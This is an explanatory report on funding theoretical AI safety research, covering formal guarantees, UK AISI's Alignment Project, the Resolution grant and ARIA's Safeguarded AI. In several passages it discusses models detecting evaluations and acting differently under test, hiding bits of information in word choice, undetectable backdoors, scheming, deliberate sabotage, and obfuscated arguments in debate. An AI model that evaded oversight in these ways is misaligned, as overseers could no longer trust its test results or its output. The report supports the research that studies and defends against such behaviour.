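# Funding theoretical research on AI guarantees from information theory, complexity theory and game theory

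## What a formal guarantee about an AI system is

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that follow human goals "without unintended or harmful behaviours", as the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) puts it. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the problem in two: preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and designing systems that don't try. Most alignment research at the large AI companies is experimental. Developers train a model, test it and correct the faults they find. A smaller group of researchers uses complexity theory, information theory and game theory to prove what can and cannot be known in advance about an advanced AI system. A positive result is a formal guarantee, meaning a proved statement that a system or procedure has some property whenever listed assumptions hold. UK AISI runs a fund of over £27 million for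 alignment research, including theory. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has backed Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines theory with experiment (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

### What testing can show

Suppose a developer runs a model on 3,000 requests drawn at random from those that users send and finds no unsafe answers. If the model fails on a random request with probability p, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5% when p = 1/1,000 and lower when p is higher, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, because the upper limit after n trials without an event is roughly 3/n. Drug companies use it for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings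 of investigating safety signals* warns that a side effect missing from the trial may still exist.

A popular chatbot can be used a million times in a morning, and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would allow 1,000 failures in that time. Tightening the bound takes many more tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million samples. They also found that failures cluster. On one template for school arithmetic problems, about 82% of a small OpenAI model's errors occurred when a particular fraction in the question was 2/7. By sampling more heavily where failures were concentrated, they cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. This method requires a description of the possible inputs, which their templates supplied but nobody has for open conversation.

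Aviation engineers faced the same difficulty decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the expected wait for a single failure is 114 years.

All these calculations assume that future inputs resemble the tested ones. A model can do well on the measure it was trained on "yet act unsafely in a different setting" (UK AISI, *Learning Theory*), for instance when an adversary writes the prompt. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release.

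A system that can recognise a test may behave differently in tests than in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 language models to sort transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The experiment did not test whether models act on this ability, and other evidence on that question is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on their behaviour. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. If a system does behave differently under test, 3,000 tests without a failure bound its failure rate in tests but not in use.

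### The parts of a guarantee

A proof covers every case its premises allow, including cases that no tester thought of. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, imagines an AI that rewrites a library for encrypting web traffic. The new code passes every test of its output, but the AI has added a conditional that depends on the secret key, so an eavesdropper could learn about the key from timing. The specification forbids such branches, so an attempt to prove that the code meets it would fail at that line.

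Every proof of a formal guarantee has three parts: a model, which is a mathematical description of the real system; assumptions, which are the conditions under which the theorem applies; and a conclusion, which is the property that follows. For example, a theorem about how an image classifier labels one photograph might model the classifier as a fixed function f from pixel values to labels. The assumption is that a new image x′ differs from the photograph x by at most some small amount r in every pixel. The conclusion is that f(x′) = f(x), so no change that small can alter the label. The theorem doesn't cover a rotated copy of the photograph, which breaks the assumption. It also doesn't guarantee that the label is right. If the classifier mistook a cat in the original photograph for a dog, it will make the same mistake on every image the theorem covers.

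The model can also differ from reality. Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) had to specify a software version and a numerical tolerance to decide whether borderline counterexamples counted. They concede that no such rule settles these cases independently of the software.

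A formal guarantee about an AI system that acts in the world requires a model of the world as well as the system. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask for a "world model" that describes the system's effects on its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification. The certificate may be a proof that covers all inputs or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Their definition requires the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, and they acknowledge that "harm" is hard to define mathematically. Trust in the system therefore depends largely on how well its surroundings have been described.

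### What the guarantee is about

Some guarantees concern a particular trained network with its weights fixed. The verification competition deals with guarantees of this kind. Each task consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The largest network in 2026 was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Two others were vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind chatbots. Their proposers had shrunk them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify. The properties involve things such as small pixel changes, aircraft collision warnings and flows in a power grid, and none of them resembles honesty. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

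Other guarantees concern a procedure for training or overseeing a system, regardless of which network it produces. *VaultGemma* (2025) introduces a language model trained under differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single training example can change the probabilities of the possible results. The guarantee follows from the training procedure, so establishing it doesn't require inspecting the weights. However, privately trained models are still less useful than ordinary ones.

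Alignment theorists would like something comparable for safe behaviour. Much of their effort goes into scalable oversight, which means methods that let people or weaker AI systems correctly judge the work of stronger ones. UK AISI describes the problem as how to reward the right behaviour even when it is "beyond humans’ ability to efficiently judge". One candidate method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. A theorem about debate would concern its rules and the answers that good play produces under them.

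A guarantee can also apply to a product, such as a piece of code, and this is where the record is strongest. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, lists an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack among the large systems that people have built with machine-checked proofs. Lean (2026), a presentation on the Lean proof language, describes privacy software in use at Amazon Web Services that is supported by more than 12,000 lines of proof. Users must still trust the tool that turns the verified source into running code, but they don't need to trust whoever wrote the source. An untrusted AI can write both the program and the proof, and a small checker can accept or reject them.

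A formal guarantee can cover only what people can specify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) contrasts a physicist's algorithm for steering a rocket, which the physicist could write as a program, with how the physicist's brain recognises their mother, which they could not. Verified code can replace the parts of an AI system that people can write as a program, and the guarantee then covers only those parts.

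### Asymptotic guarantees and impossibility results

UK AISI's alignment team thinks that experiments on current models may be too weak to establish safety and that full formal verification may be too hard. It aims for an intermediate standard, the asymptotic guarantee, under which the chance of unsafe behaviour falls below any tolerance ε above zero once quantities such as data and training time are large enough. Resolution reports that theorems of this type exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and reward, but not for neural networks, and it does not intend to prove them for neural networks. It plans instead to make assumptions about the training process, prove that safety follows from them, and then bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as it can.

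Guarantees of this form have two weaknesses. First, "large enough" may exceed any real budget, and a purely asymptotic theorem need not give a figure. Second, the remaining error ε matters more than its size suggests. Standard learning theory treats errors as random, but UK AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced AI might choose where they fall. An assistant that errs on one request in 1,000 is tolerable if the errors are random, but the same rate is not reassuring if they all fall on requests where sabotage would benefit the AI.

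An impossibility result, by contrast, proves that no method of a given kind can do a given task under stated assumptions. For example, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states that no universal procedure can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". One obstacle is that some questions are undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers all of them correctly, however long it runs. The other is that some decidable questions are intractable, which means that an algorithm exists but would take impossibly long in the worst case.

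Worst-case results about universal verification do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) acknowledges despite its pessimism about alignment in general. A checker can also be incomplete, meaning that it sometimes returns no answer. The tools in the verification competition routinely do this. The scoring awards 10 points for a correct verdict, deducts 150 for a wrong one, and deducts nothing for running out of time.

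### The three disciplines

Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem, especially computing time, grow with the size of the problem. For an input of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to finish in practice. Theorists call a problem hard when no efficient method can solve it. They can seldom prove that a problem is hard, so many of their results rest on a hardness assumption, an unproved but widely held belief that a certain problem has no efficient solution. Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. A school timetable, for example, may take days to construct but only minutes to check for clashes. Complexity theorists study this gap using a powerful but untrusted prover and a weaker, trusted verifier that checks the prover's claims. These roles resemble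 those of a more capable AI and the person overseeing it. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks when such oversight schemes provably work, when they are impossible, and how large their errors can be.

Information theory measures information and the limits on sending it. Its basic quantity, entropy, is the average uncertainty about an outcome, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, while a toss of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 because the result is nearly certain. Channel capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can pass information through a noisy medium with as few errors as desired. A line that flips one bit in ten at random can carry about 0.53 bits of reliable message per bit sent. When the theory is applied to AI, the medium is the model's output. Whenever a model can choose between two equally good wordings, the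 choice can carry one bit to a reader who knows the code. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* therefore looks for limits on what AI systems can hide in their text, and on whether an inspector can find a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger input. Cryptography is relevant because a message can be present in full and still be unreadable to anyone with limited computing time.

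Game theory studies choices whose results depend on the choices of others. Each player has a set of possible strategies and a payoff for every combination of the players' strategies. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. If all drivers keep left, no driver gains by switching to the right. Keeping right is also an equilibrium, and the definition does not determine which one a country will adopt. This matters for AI because a training scheme may have a safe equilibrium that training never reaches. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce it. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* calls for incentives that would lead a strategic AI to reveal what it knows, and for predictions about players with great but limited reasoning power.

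Supporters of this work argue that tests on today's models cannot give enough confidence about far more capable ones before someone builds them, and that theorems under idealised assumptions would provide at least some of the missing confidence. Others would rather fund experiments on current models or proofs about ordinary software, because they doubt that the theorems will apply to trained networks or be ready in time.

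## Why some funders pay for guarantees

UK AISI, through its Alignment Project fund, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, have both put large sums into theory of this kind. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Both funders think that the methods used to keep today's models behaving as intended will probably fail on far more capable ones. They have differed over how much of the solution should be mathematical, although in 2026 Coefficient Giving put a very large sum into an organisation built around theory.

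### The Alignment Project

The fund opened with over £15 million on 30 July 2025, the date of UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026, new partners and further money had raised the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this, about a fifth. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists computing time and advice from the institute's researchers among the other benefits.

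The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Australia's AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, and two British public research funders among the backers. The British funders are UK Research and Innovation and ARIA, which runs its own programme on guaranteed safety. The other backers include several philanthropies and private investors, and four companies that develop or host advanced models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services). Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that Canada's small contribution pays for four Canadian projects drawing on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics. The companies are helping to pay for research into the dangers of their own products. OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that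 its money lets UK AISI fund more of the projects it had already vetted, and that OpenAI has no influence on the selection.

The call for proposals covered eleven research areas, which UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The first is information theory and cryptography, followed by computational complexity theory and then economic theory and game theory. The next three are probabilistic methods, learning theory and guarantees for reinforcement learning. The last five are cognitive science, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), benchmark design, methods for adjusting a model after its main training, and AI control, which tries to prevent harm from a system that may be working against its overseers. UK AISI deliberately chose areas that it thought AI safety researchers underrate. Experimental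 projects were also eligible for the £27 million.

UK AISI's alignment team chose many of the questions by a particular method. It takes a proposed technique and sketches a safety case for it, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The sketch has gaps, and the team looks for gaps that it can restate as well-defined problems in an existing field. Its sketch for debate rests on four claims:

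- Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers, provided the systems play it well.
- The systems will behave in much the same way after release.
- Answers that are correct most of the time are good enough for safety.

A theorem about the rules of debate can support the second claim. The first claim needs evidence about training, and the other two depend largely on where and how people use the system. UK AISI therefore expects a guarantee to be one part of a safety case, alongside tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internals.

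The fund's future is unclear. In February 2026 the institute and the UK government promised a second round that summer. By August, according to the fund's website, applications were closed and the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer further academic grants. The website gave no reason for the change. The other schemes listed in UK AISI's *Grants* are older than the Alignment Project and do not replace it. One is the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers up to £200,000 per project for work on subjects such as cyber-attacks and safeguards against misuse. The other supports 20 projects on risks to society's systems, such as energy grids and financial markets, and has closed to new applicants. Meanwhile, several people behind the Alignment Project, including Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had co-founded Resolution.

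### Coefficient Giving's call of 2025

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical research on AI safety. Most of the 21 areas it listed were experimental, such as finding inputs that defeat a model's safety training, testing whether models pretend to be aligned, and looking for signs of misbehaviour inside the network. Only two areas were in the group called "Trust from first principles".

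The name comes from a comparison with engineering. The funder argued that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets more because engineers have validated theories of how they work than because of direct trial and error. Nobody has a theory of that quality for neural networks. The comparison describes this gap well but gives less reason to think that anyone can fill it soon. Rocket designers could draw on centuries of physics and astronomy, and they still test engines on the ground. Theorists of neural networks have much less earlier work to build on.

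The first of the two areas concerns behaviour too rare for tests to catch. Suppose a model would assist a saboteur on one request in ten billion. Random testing would almost certainly never reveal this, yet a popular model could receive such a request within months. Coefficient Giving's detailed guide to the call adopts a formulation by the researchers Wu and Hilton, in which the task is to estimate the probability that a trained model's output has some property, given an exact description of the distribution of its inputs, even when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs that make the behaviour more likely and then corrects the estimate for that bias. It fails if nobody can find any input that triggers the behaviour. Another, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the network and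 calculates how much of it lies in the region that produces the behaviour. The funder favoured this approach because it might work on behaviour that a search would never find. It also wanted researchers to try their methods on events common enough to count by brute force, so that they could check the estimates.

Such an estimate is not a proof, and it has the same problem with open conversation as Kim and colleagues' sampling method. It would still address testing's most important weakness at scale, and the call marked it as a favourite topic.

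The second area was the theory of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to settle on one of the many solutions that fit the data. Coefficient Giving hoped that such a theory could be used to estimate how likely a model is to scheme, that is, to hide its own aims while appearing to comply. But it preferred, wherever possible, to answer questions about current models with thorough experiments rather than mathematics. It saw a need for theory where a question involves every possible input or output, because no experiment can search them all, and it expected such questions to become more common as AI systems improve. Applicants had to avoid relying heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic settings and to check that real networks do not commonly violate their theoretical claims, two requirements that would exclude a good deal of pure theory.

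The funder was even more wary of entirely new research agendas for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It invited such proposals but set a high bar. It wrote that the topic was promising in the abstract but had "failed to make clear progress", and that its staff might be unable to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. One reader, commenting on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, regretted that the call gave so little emphasis to how to build an AI system that does what its developer intends, and did not expect much from the part about new agendas.

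### The grant to Resolution

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) calls it Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever. It is four times the sum set aside for the whole 2025 call and more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, which comes to about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. It is much smaller than Coefficient Giving's total AI safety funding, which the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates at about $400 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026.

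Resolution brings together researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a small nonprofit that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how networks learn. Timaeus started in 2023 with $143,000 from donors working through Manifund. Its head of research, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to do this work. Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

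Resolution's stated aim is "higher confidence". It wants reasons to believe, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that the training will go well. Developers can observe a model in training and in tests of their own design, but they need to know whether the good behaviour they see there will continue on large, long tasks in the outside world, where they cannot easily control conditions. Resolution considers most of the companies' methods reactive, meaning that they may work but give little insight into when they will fail. It looks for better reasons in asymptotic guarantees and in a scientific understanding of how networks learn, which might let researchers use the training data and training process to rule out some outcomes. Resolution doesn't think any single line of work is highly likely to succeed, so it plans to pursue several at once, and it says that all of them could fail.

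Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them access to the best models. They stayed outside partly so they could speak out if they found only obstacles to alignment. They also feared that urgent work on current models would crowd out everything else there, and they acknowledge that this could happen at Resolution too.

The grant looks like a change of mind at Coefficient Giving, which a year earlier had preferred experiments wherever they were possible. Resolution says larger bets now make sense because AI systems have become good enough to help produce theory and safety funders have more money. The grant also fits the old criteria better than its size suggests, since Resolution combines theory with experiment and its leaders have long records in both. The speed is more surprising, as Resolution reports that the funder confirmed the grant six weeks after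 their first conversation. The 2025 call allowed about two months to decide on an ordinary full proposal, and the funder had doubted that it could judge new agendas at all. The last $52 million depends on conditions about hiring and computing, and Resolution mentions none about research results.

### Schmidt Sciences and the National Science Foundation

Smaller programmes have also asked for theory. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out the priorities of Schmidt Sciences, the foundation created by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. It compares building advanced AI to alchemy, because developers add data and computing power and hope that desirable properties appear. Several of its questions are for theorists. Which problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find? What can a weak overseer verify about a stronger model, and can it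 put an upper bound on the worst-case risk? How well do theories of inductive biases predict what real networks learn, and when do they fail?

The foundation nevertheless wants its money to produce more experiments on oversight. It observes that most work on the subject has been theoretical, and that models have only recently become capable enough for researchers to study the proposed schemes in practice. On this view, theory supplies predictions, and the urgent task is to test them. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Schmidt Sciences' grants for AI safety at about $10 million in 2025 and forecasts about $20 million in 2026.

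Public money was already going to high-assurance research in 2023, when the US National Science Foundation, in partnership with Open Philanthropy, began a programme of about $20 million on "safe learning-enabled systems". The programme was for foundational research on machine learning systems whose designers could ensure safety with high confidence.

### Work that people cannot judge

The funders' central argument starts from the need for every test to have a judge who can tell a good result from a bad one. If an AI system designs a training method that no human researcher fully understands, a panel of researchers might approve a flawed or sabotaged design. Open Philanthropy noted in its 2025 call that most current safety techniques rely on the model being unable to outsmart people completely. Once a model can do so, it might pass its tests because it is safe or because it has learned to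 satisfy its examiners.

Experimenters have a partial answer, which UK AISI calls sandwiching. People without expertise work on a task with a model's help, and researchers compare the result with what an expert can do alone. If the results match, the method has made up for the lack of expertise under controlled conditions. However, alignment methods may work unusually well on tasks that people can easily oversee, so more of the same experiments would not settle how the method performs on tasks that are harder to oversee.

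The best reason to pay for guarantees is that theory can turn a question that nobody can test into one that researchers can investigate now. No experiment on current questions can show that debate will give correct answers to questions beyond every human expert. A theorem might show that it does so at any level of difficulty, provided that the arguments are stable, which roughly means that small errors about individual steps do not change the final answer. Researchers can already investigate stability by making small changes to the steps and measuring the effect. This also answers the complaint that every theorem rests on assumptions, since part of a theorem's value is identifying which assumptions need checking.

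Some assumptions may be as hard to check as the original question, though. Debate relies on a judge, and human judges may make systematic errors, either on particular topics or because some kinds of argument mislead them. A theorem that allows only for random errors would not cover this case. UK AISI lists systematic human error as an open problem and says that researchers are far from being able to build safety cases on asymptotic guarantees. Theorists may be unable to meet the need for theory that the argument establishes.

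### Knowing what cannot work

An impossibility result can show that a whole class of methods won't work, while a failed experiment shows only that one method didn't work on the models tested. UK AISI expects impossibility results to help researchers focus on approaches that could work.

A result saves more effort the more closely its assumptions match practice. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection can detect, given a hardness assumption from cryptography. One of the constructions needs a network with a special algebraic structure, and UK AISI's list of open problems includes finding a more general method that requires less of this structure. The result gives regulators a reason not to certify models by inspection alone when the developer may be malicious, but it is much less informative about networks that acquired bad behaviour through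 ordinary training.

Debate is a clearer case of an obstacle that redirected research. Researchers found that in some versions of debate, a dishonest player could quickly produce an obfuscated argument, which is long and has a flaw that neither side can find. An honest opponent might need exponentially more time to refute it. UK AISI credits experiments with revealing this problem. Theorists then designed a new version, prover-estimator debate, which aims to avoid it. Theory helped researchers define the problem precisely and look for a way around it, so theory and experiments together saved effort.

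### What the AI companies leave undone

Resolution contends that most safety research at the AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, though it gives no count of projects or staff to support this. OpenAI partly agrees. It puts much of its own alignment effort into methods that it can scale up along with its models, and it says the companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry. This suggests a sensible division of labour, since experiments on the newest models require access and computing power that universities lack, while a theorist can often work with very little of either.

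Other evidence that the companies neglect theory is weaker than it looks. *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions* lists problems on which members of Anthropic's alignment team would like to see progress but, in many cases, lack the capacity to work themselves. This shows a shortage of researchers, but not that Anthropic neglects theory in particular. The companies have also produced some theory. Irving and two colleagues proposed debate at OpenAI in 2018, and UK AISI's theorists have since done much to develop it.

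Even if the companies do neglect theory, they may have good reason. Resolution itself acknowledges that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers build the largest models. A company that has watched a field for years without finding anything to use might reasonably spend its money elsewhere.

OpenAI's other reason avoids this difficulty because it treats theory as insurance. Today's dominant methods may not scale as developers expect, and the world would then need research that doesn't depend on them. Such research can be worth funding even if it probably won't be needed. Its value depends on whether the theory would still apply if current methods failed. A theorem that holds for any sufficiently capable learner might well still apply, but one that assumes training works roughly as it does now could fail at the same time as the experiments.

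### Proof as a filter

Researchers can improve a safety score without making anything safer. A program that detects lies, for example, may do better on a benchmark because it has picked up quirks in how the benchmark's lies are worded. A mathematical claim is harder to inflate this way, because the conclusion either follows from the premises or doesn't. Resolution therefore goes as far as saying that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". It believes that theory gives researchers a better way to choose between promising and unpromising directions, especially as AI systems begin to generate far more research than people can read.

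The slogan holds only for errors in reasoning, because a proof can be valid even when its definitions miss what people care about. The theorems about prover-estimator debate, for instance, concern correct answers. But many important questions have no answer that anyone can establish with certainty, and the most one can ask of an AI system is its honest best guess. UK AISI points out that the current theorems guarantee nothing for such questions, so the debate could produce any answer.

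Resolution largely accepts this. Its founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They also describe their own theories as toy versions of the real thing, so an experiment could always add to the confidence a proof gives. They want to use both proof and experiment to filter out false results. Suppose each lets through one false result in five. If their mistakes are independent, only one false result in 25 passes both. But if the same misunderstanding shaped the definition and the experiment, the second filter may add almost nothing.

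### Recruiting outsiders

The Alignment Project also set out to enlarge the field. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), UK AISI seeks expertise from researchers "who may have never considered this topic before", and Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, describes an invitation-only meeting in London with the same purpose. For decades, complexity theorists have studied provers and verifiers, and economists have studied how to get honest reports from people with something to hide. UK AISI's alignment team estimated that there were enough existing problems for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment.

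Tools imported from other fields can rest on assumptions that don't suit AI. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll proved that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker might do is best off with a linear contract, which pays the worker a fixed share of the output. This result could help with controlling an AI system with unknown abilities, except that the proof assumes the worker can't do anything, such as sabotage, that would severely harm the employer. With advanced AI, that harm is the main worry. UK AISI asks economists to find the best arrangement without this assumption. The fund wanted outsiders for problems like this one, which a newcomer can understand at once and whose answer would matter. They will have to prove new theorems, because the existing ones don't cover severe harm.

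A further difficulty is deciding whether outside researchers should work separately or together. When they planned the Alignment Project, UK AISI's researchers described most of the open questions as modular, meaning that a specialist could solve one without progress on the others or a full picture of the safety case. That favours many separate grants to universities. Resolution, which some of the same people helped to found, instead expects the main gains to come where fields meet, and wants researchers to talk regularly in the same building. It argues that if separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have time for very few exchanges.

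Both judgements could be right about different problems. A specialist working alone can tighten a bound in a published theorem, but people who understand both game theory and neural networks are needed to work out whether training reaches the equilibrium that the theorem describes. The two approaches compete for staff. Resolution admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may be recruiting the same people whom new groups need as founders. It has no plans to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring.

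## The case for spending the money elsewhere

Funders who want to reduce the dangers of AI can pay for many things besides theory. Some researchers would put experiments on real models first. Others accept the need for proof but want proofs about the code and plans that AI systems produce, because they consider the systems themselves too complicated to prove things about. Campaigners, including an institute that once specialised in alignment theory, would rather fund efforts to persuade governments to slow or stop AI development.

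### Experiments before theory

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer science professor known for proving theorems, also works on alignment at OpenAI, according to his biography. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), on the blog Windows on Theory, he predicted that AI would reach roughly human-level technical ability within two to four years and would largely be a scaled-up version of current models. If he is right, much of what researchers learn by developing safety methods on today's models should carry over to later ones. He therefore doubts any approach that shows no sign of working on current models. Most alignment theory would fail that test today, since Resolution itself admits that no nonprofit's theory has yet changed how developers build the largest models.

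Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic researcher speaking for himself, maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, many times more than any network in the 2026 verification competition. He also says that a proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact will be irrelevant to the real system. These objections count against guarantees about a single trained network with fixed weights. A theorem about the rules of debate doesn't require reasoning about the weights, but it has to assume something about how the trained systems will behave in the debate.

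Barak suspects that the algorithms inside AI systems are inherently messy. If so, a description simple enough for people to follow would be less reliable than one that matched the system in 99.999% of cases, and for safety he prefers reliability to understanding. He was writing about interpretability, but a theorist who wants a tidy mathematical model of a network faces the same difficulty. Barak also denies that people need to understand a complex system fully to align it, since they already control companies and large programs through specifications, regulations and contracts. The comparison with companies makes AI seem easier to control than it is, because a regulator knows roughly what a company's staff want and can fine or prosecute them.

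Barak doesn't expect a single brilliant idea to solve AI safety, just as no single idea solved computer security. Cryptographers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for fingerprinting files, in 1996. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems were still using MD5 in 2020. For a funder, this means that finding a flaw or proving a theorem achieves little until somebody builds the result into working systems. He wants developers to start work now on monitoring, evaluation and ways to correct faults, and to reserve a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power for safety.

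One of Barak's own examples, aviation safety, supports the theorists' case, however. Only about one commercial flight in 16 million now ends in a fatal accident, but deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold, and Barak says AI developers don't have 50 years. Learning from accidents also requires that people survive them and can still change the design. Barak is less worried about this than the funders of theory are, because he thinks humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence.

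Barak's goal is close to UK AISI's. He wants AI systems to comply with a written specification to any required number of "nines" of reliability, perhaps by spending more on safety as the requirement rises, and he says nobody knows how to do this. A proof that a method achieved it would be an asymptotic guarantee. Barak and UK AISI therefore disagree mainly about whether theorems or experiments are more likely to produce such reliability.

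Advocates of mathematical guarantees reply by citing the history of engineering. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for having a theory but a weaker one for funding theory before experiments, because engineers had many fallen bridges to learn from and the loads on a bridge follow laws they could measure.

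The more serious reply is that AI might make the world different from the conditions in which developers tested it. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume this will happen, because widespread use of powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. Barak's expectation that lessons will carry over is most doubtful here, because it is more about how similar the models will be than about the world they will work in.

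Some researchers think existing alignment methods may be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. These changes of mind are weak evidence, and Transformer argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. If the optimists are right, both theory and further alignment experiments are less urgent.

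### Proofs about what AI produces

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. Its founding idea was that people could use a powerful AI system safely without understanding it, provided they checked its output mathematically before letting it affect the world. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, called the checking system a "gatekeeper" and planned it roughly as follows:

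1. Experts, with AI assistance, write a mathematical model of the part of the world that matters for a task, such as a power grid, and a specification of what counts as harm. People audit every change.
2. Developers train an AI controller for the task, favouring networks that are easy to verify.
3. AI models search for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the modelled world.
4. A proof checker, which engineers have itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the proof. The controller goes into use only if the checker accepts it.

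One specification in the plan requires the controller to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The proof has to establish such a bound, P(unsafe | C) ≤ p, for every starting condition C in an infinite set of plausible ones.

As with verified code, nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework paper, adds a safeguard against an AI that uses its answers to influence people. If the proof also establishes that the task has only one correct solution, the AI can only give that solution or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of its own choosing.

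Dalrymple hoped to refute three common beliefs: that nobody can specify real-world safety formally, that AI systems trained to meet such a specification would be uncompetitive, and that nobody would use them even if they worked. Dalrymple planned a demonstration in one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials, to show potential benefits worth billions of pounds. The ultimate aim was political. In a simplified game-theoretic model, Dalrymple calculated that countries could reach an equilibrium in which they all used superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. The equilibrium required the dangerous period to end in less than 15 years, and verified systems to yield more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

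#### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Ammann considered Hatfield-Dodds's talk and an essay by Andrew Dickson the most substantive critiques she had seen. Dickson mainly objects that a proof applies to a system of symbols and rules, and nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or human behaviour. No drone or driverless car has a proof that it could not cause harm, although such a proof would make it far more valuable.

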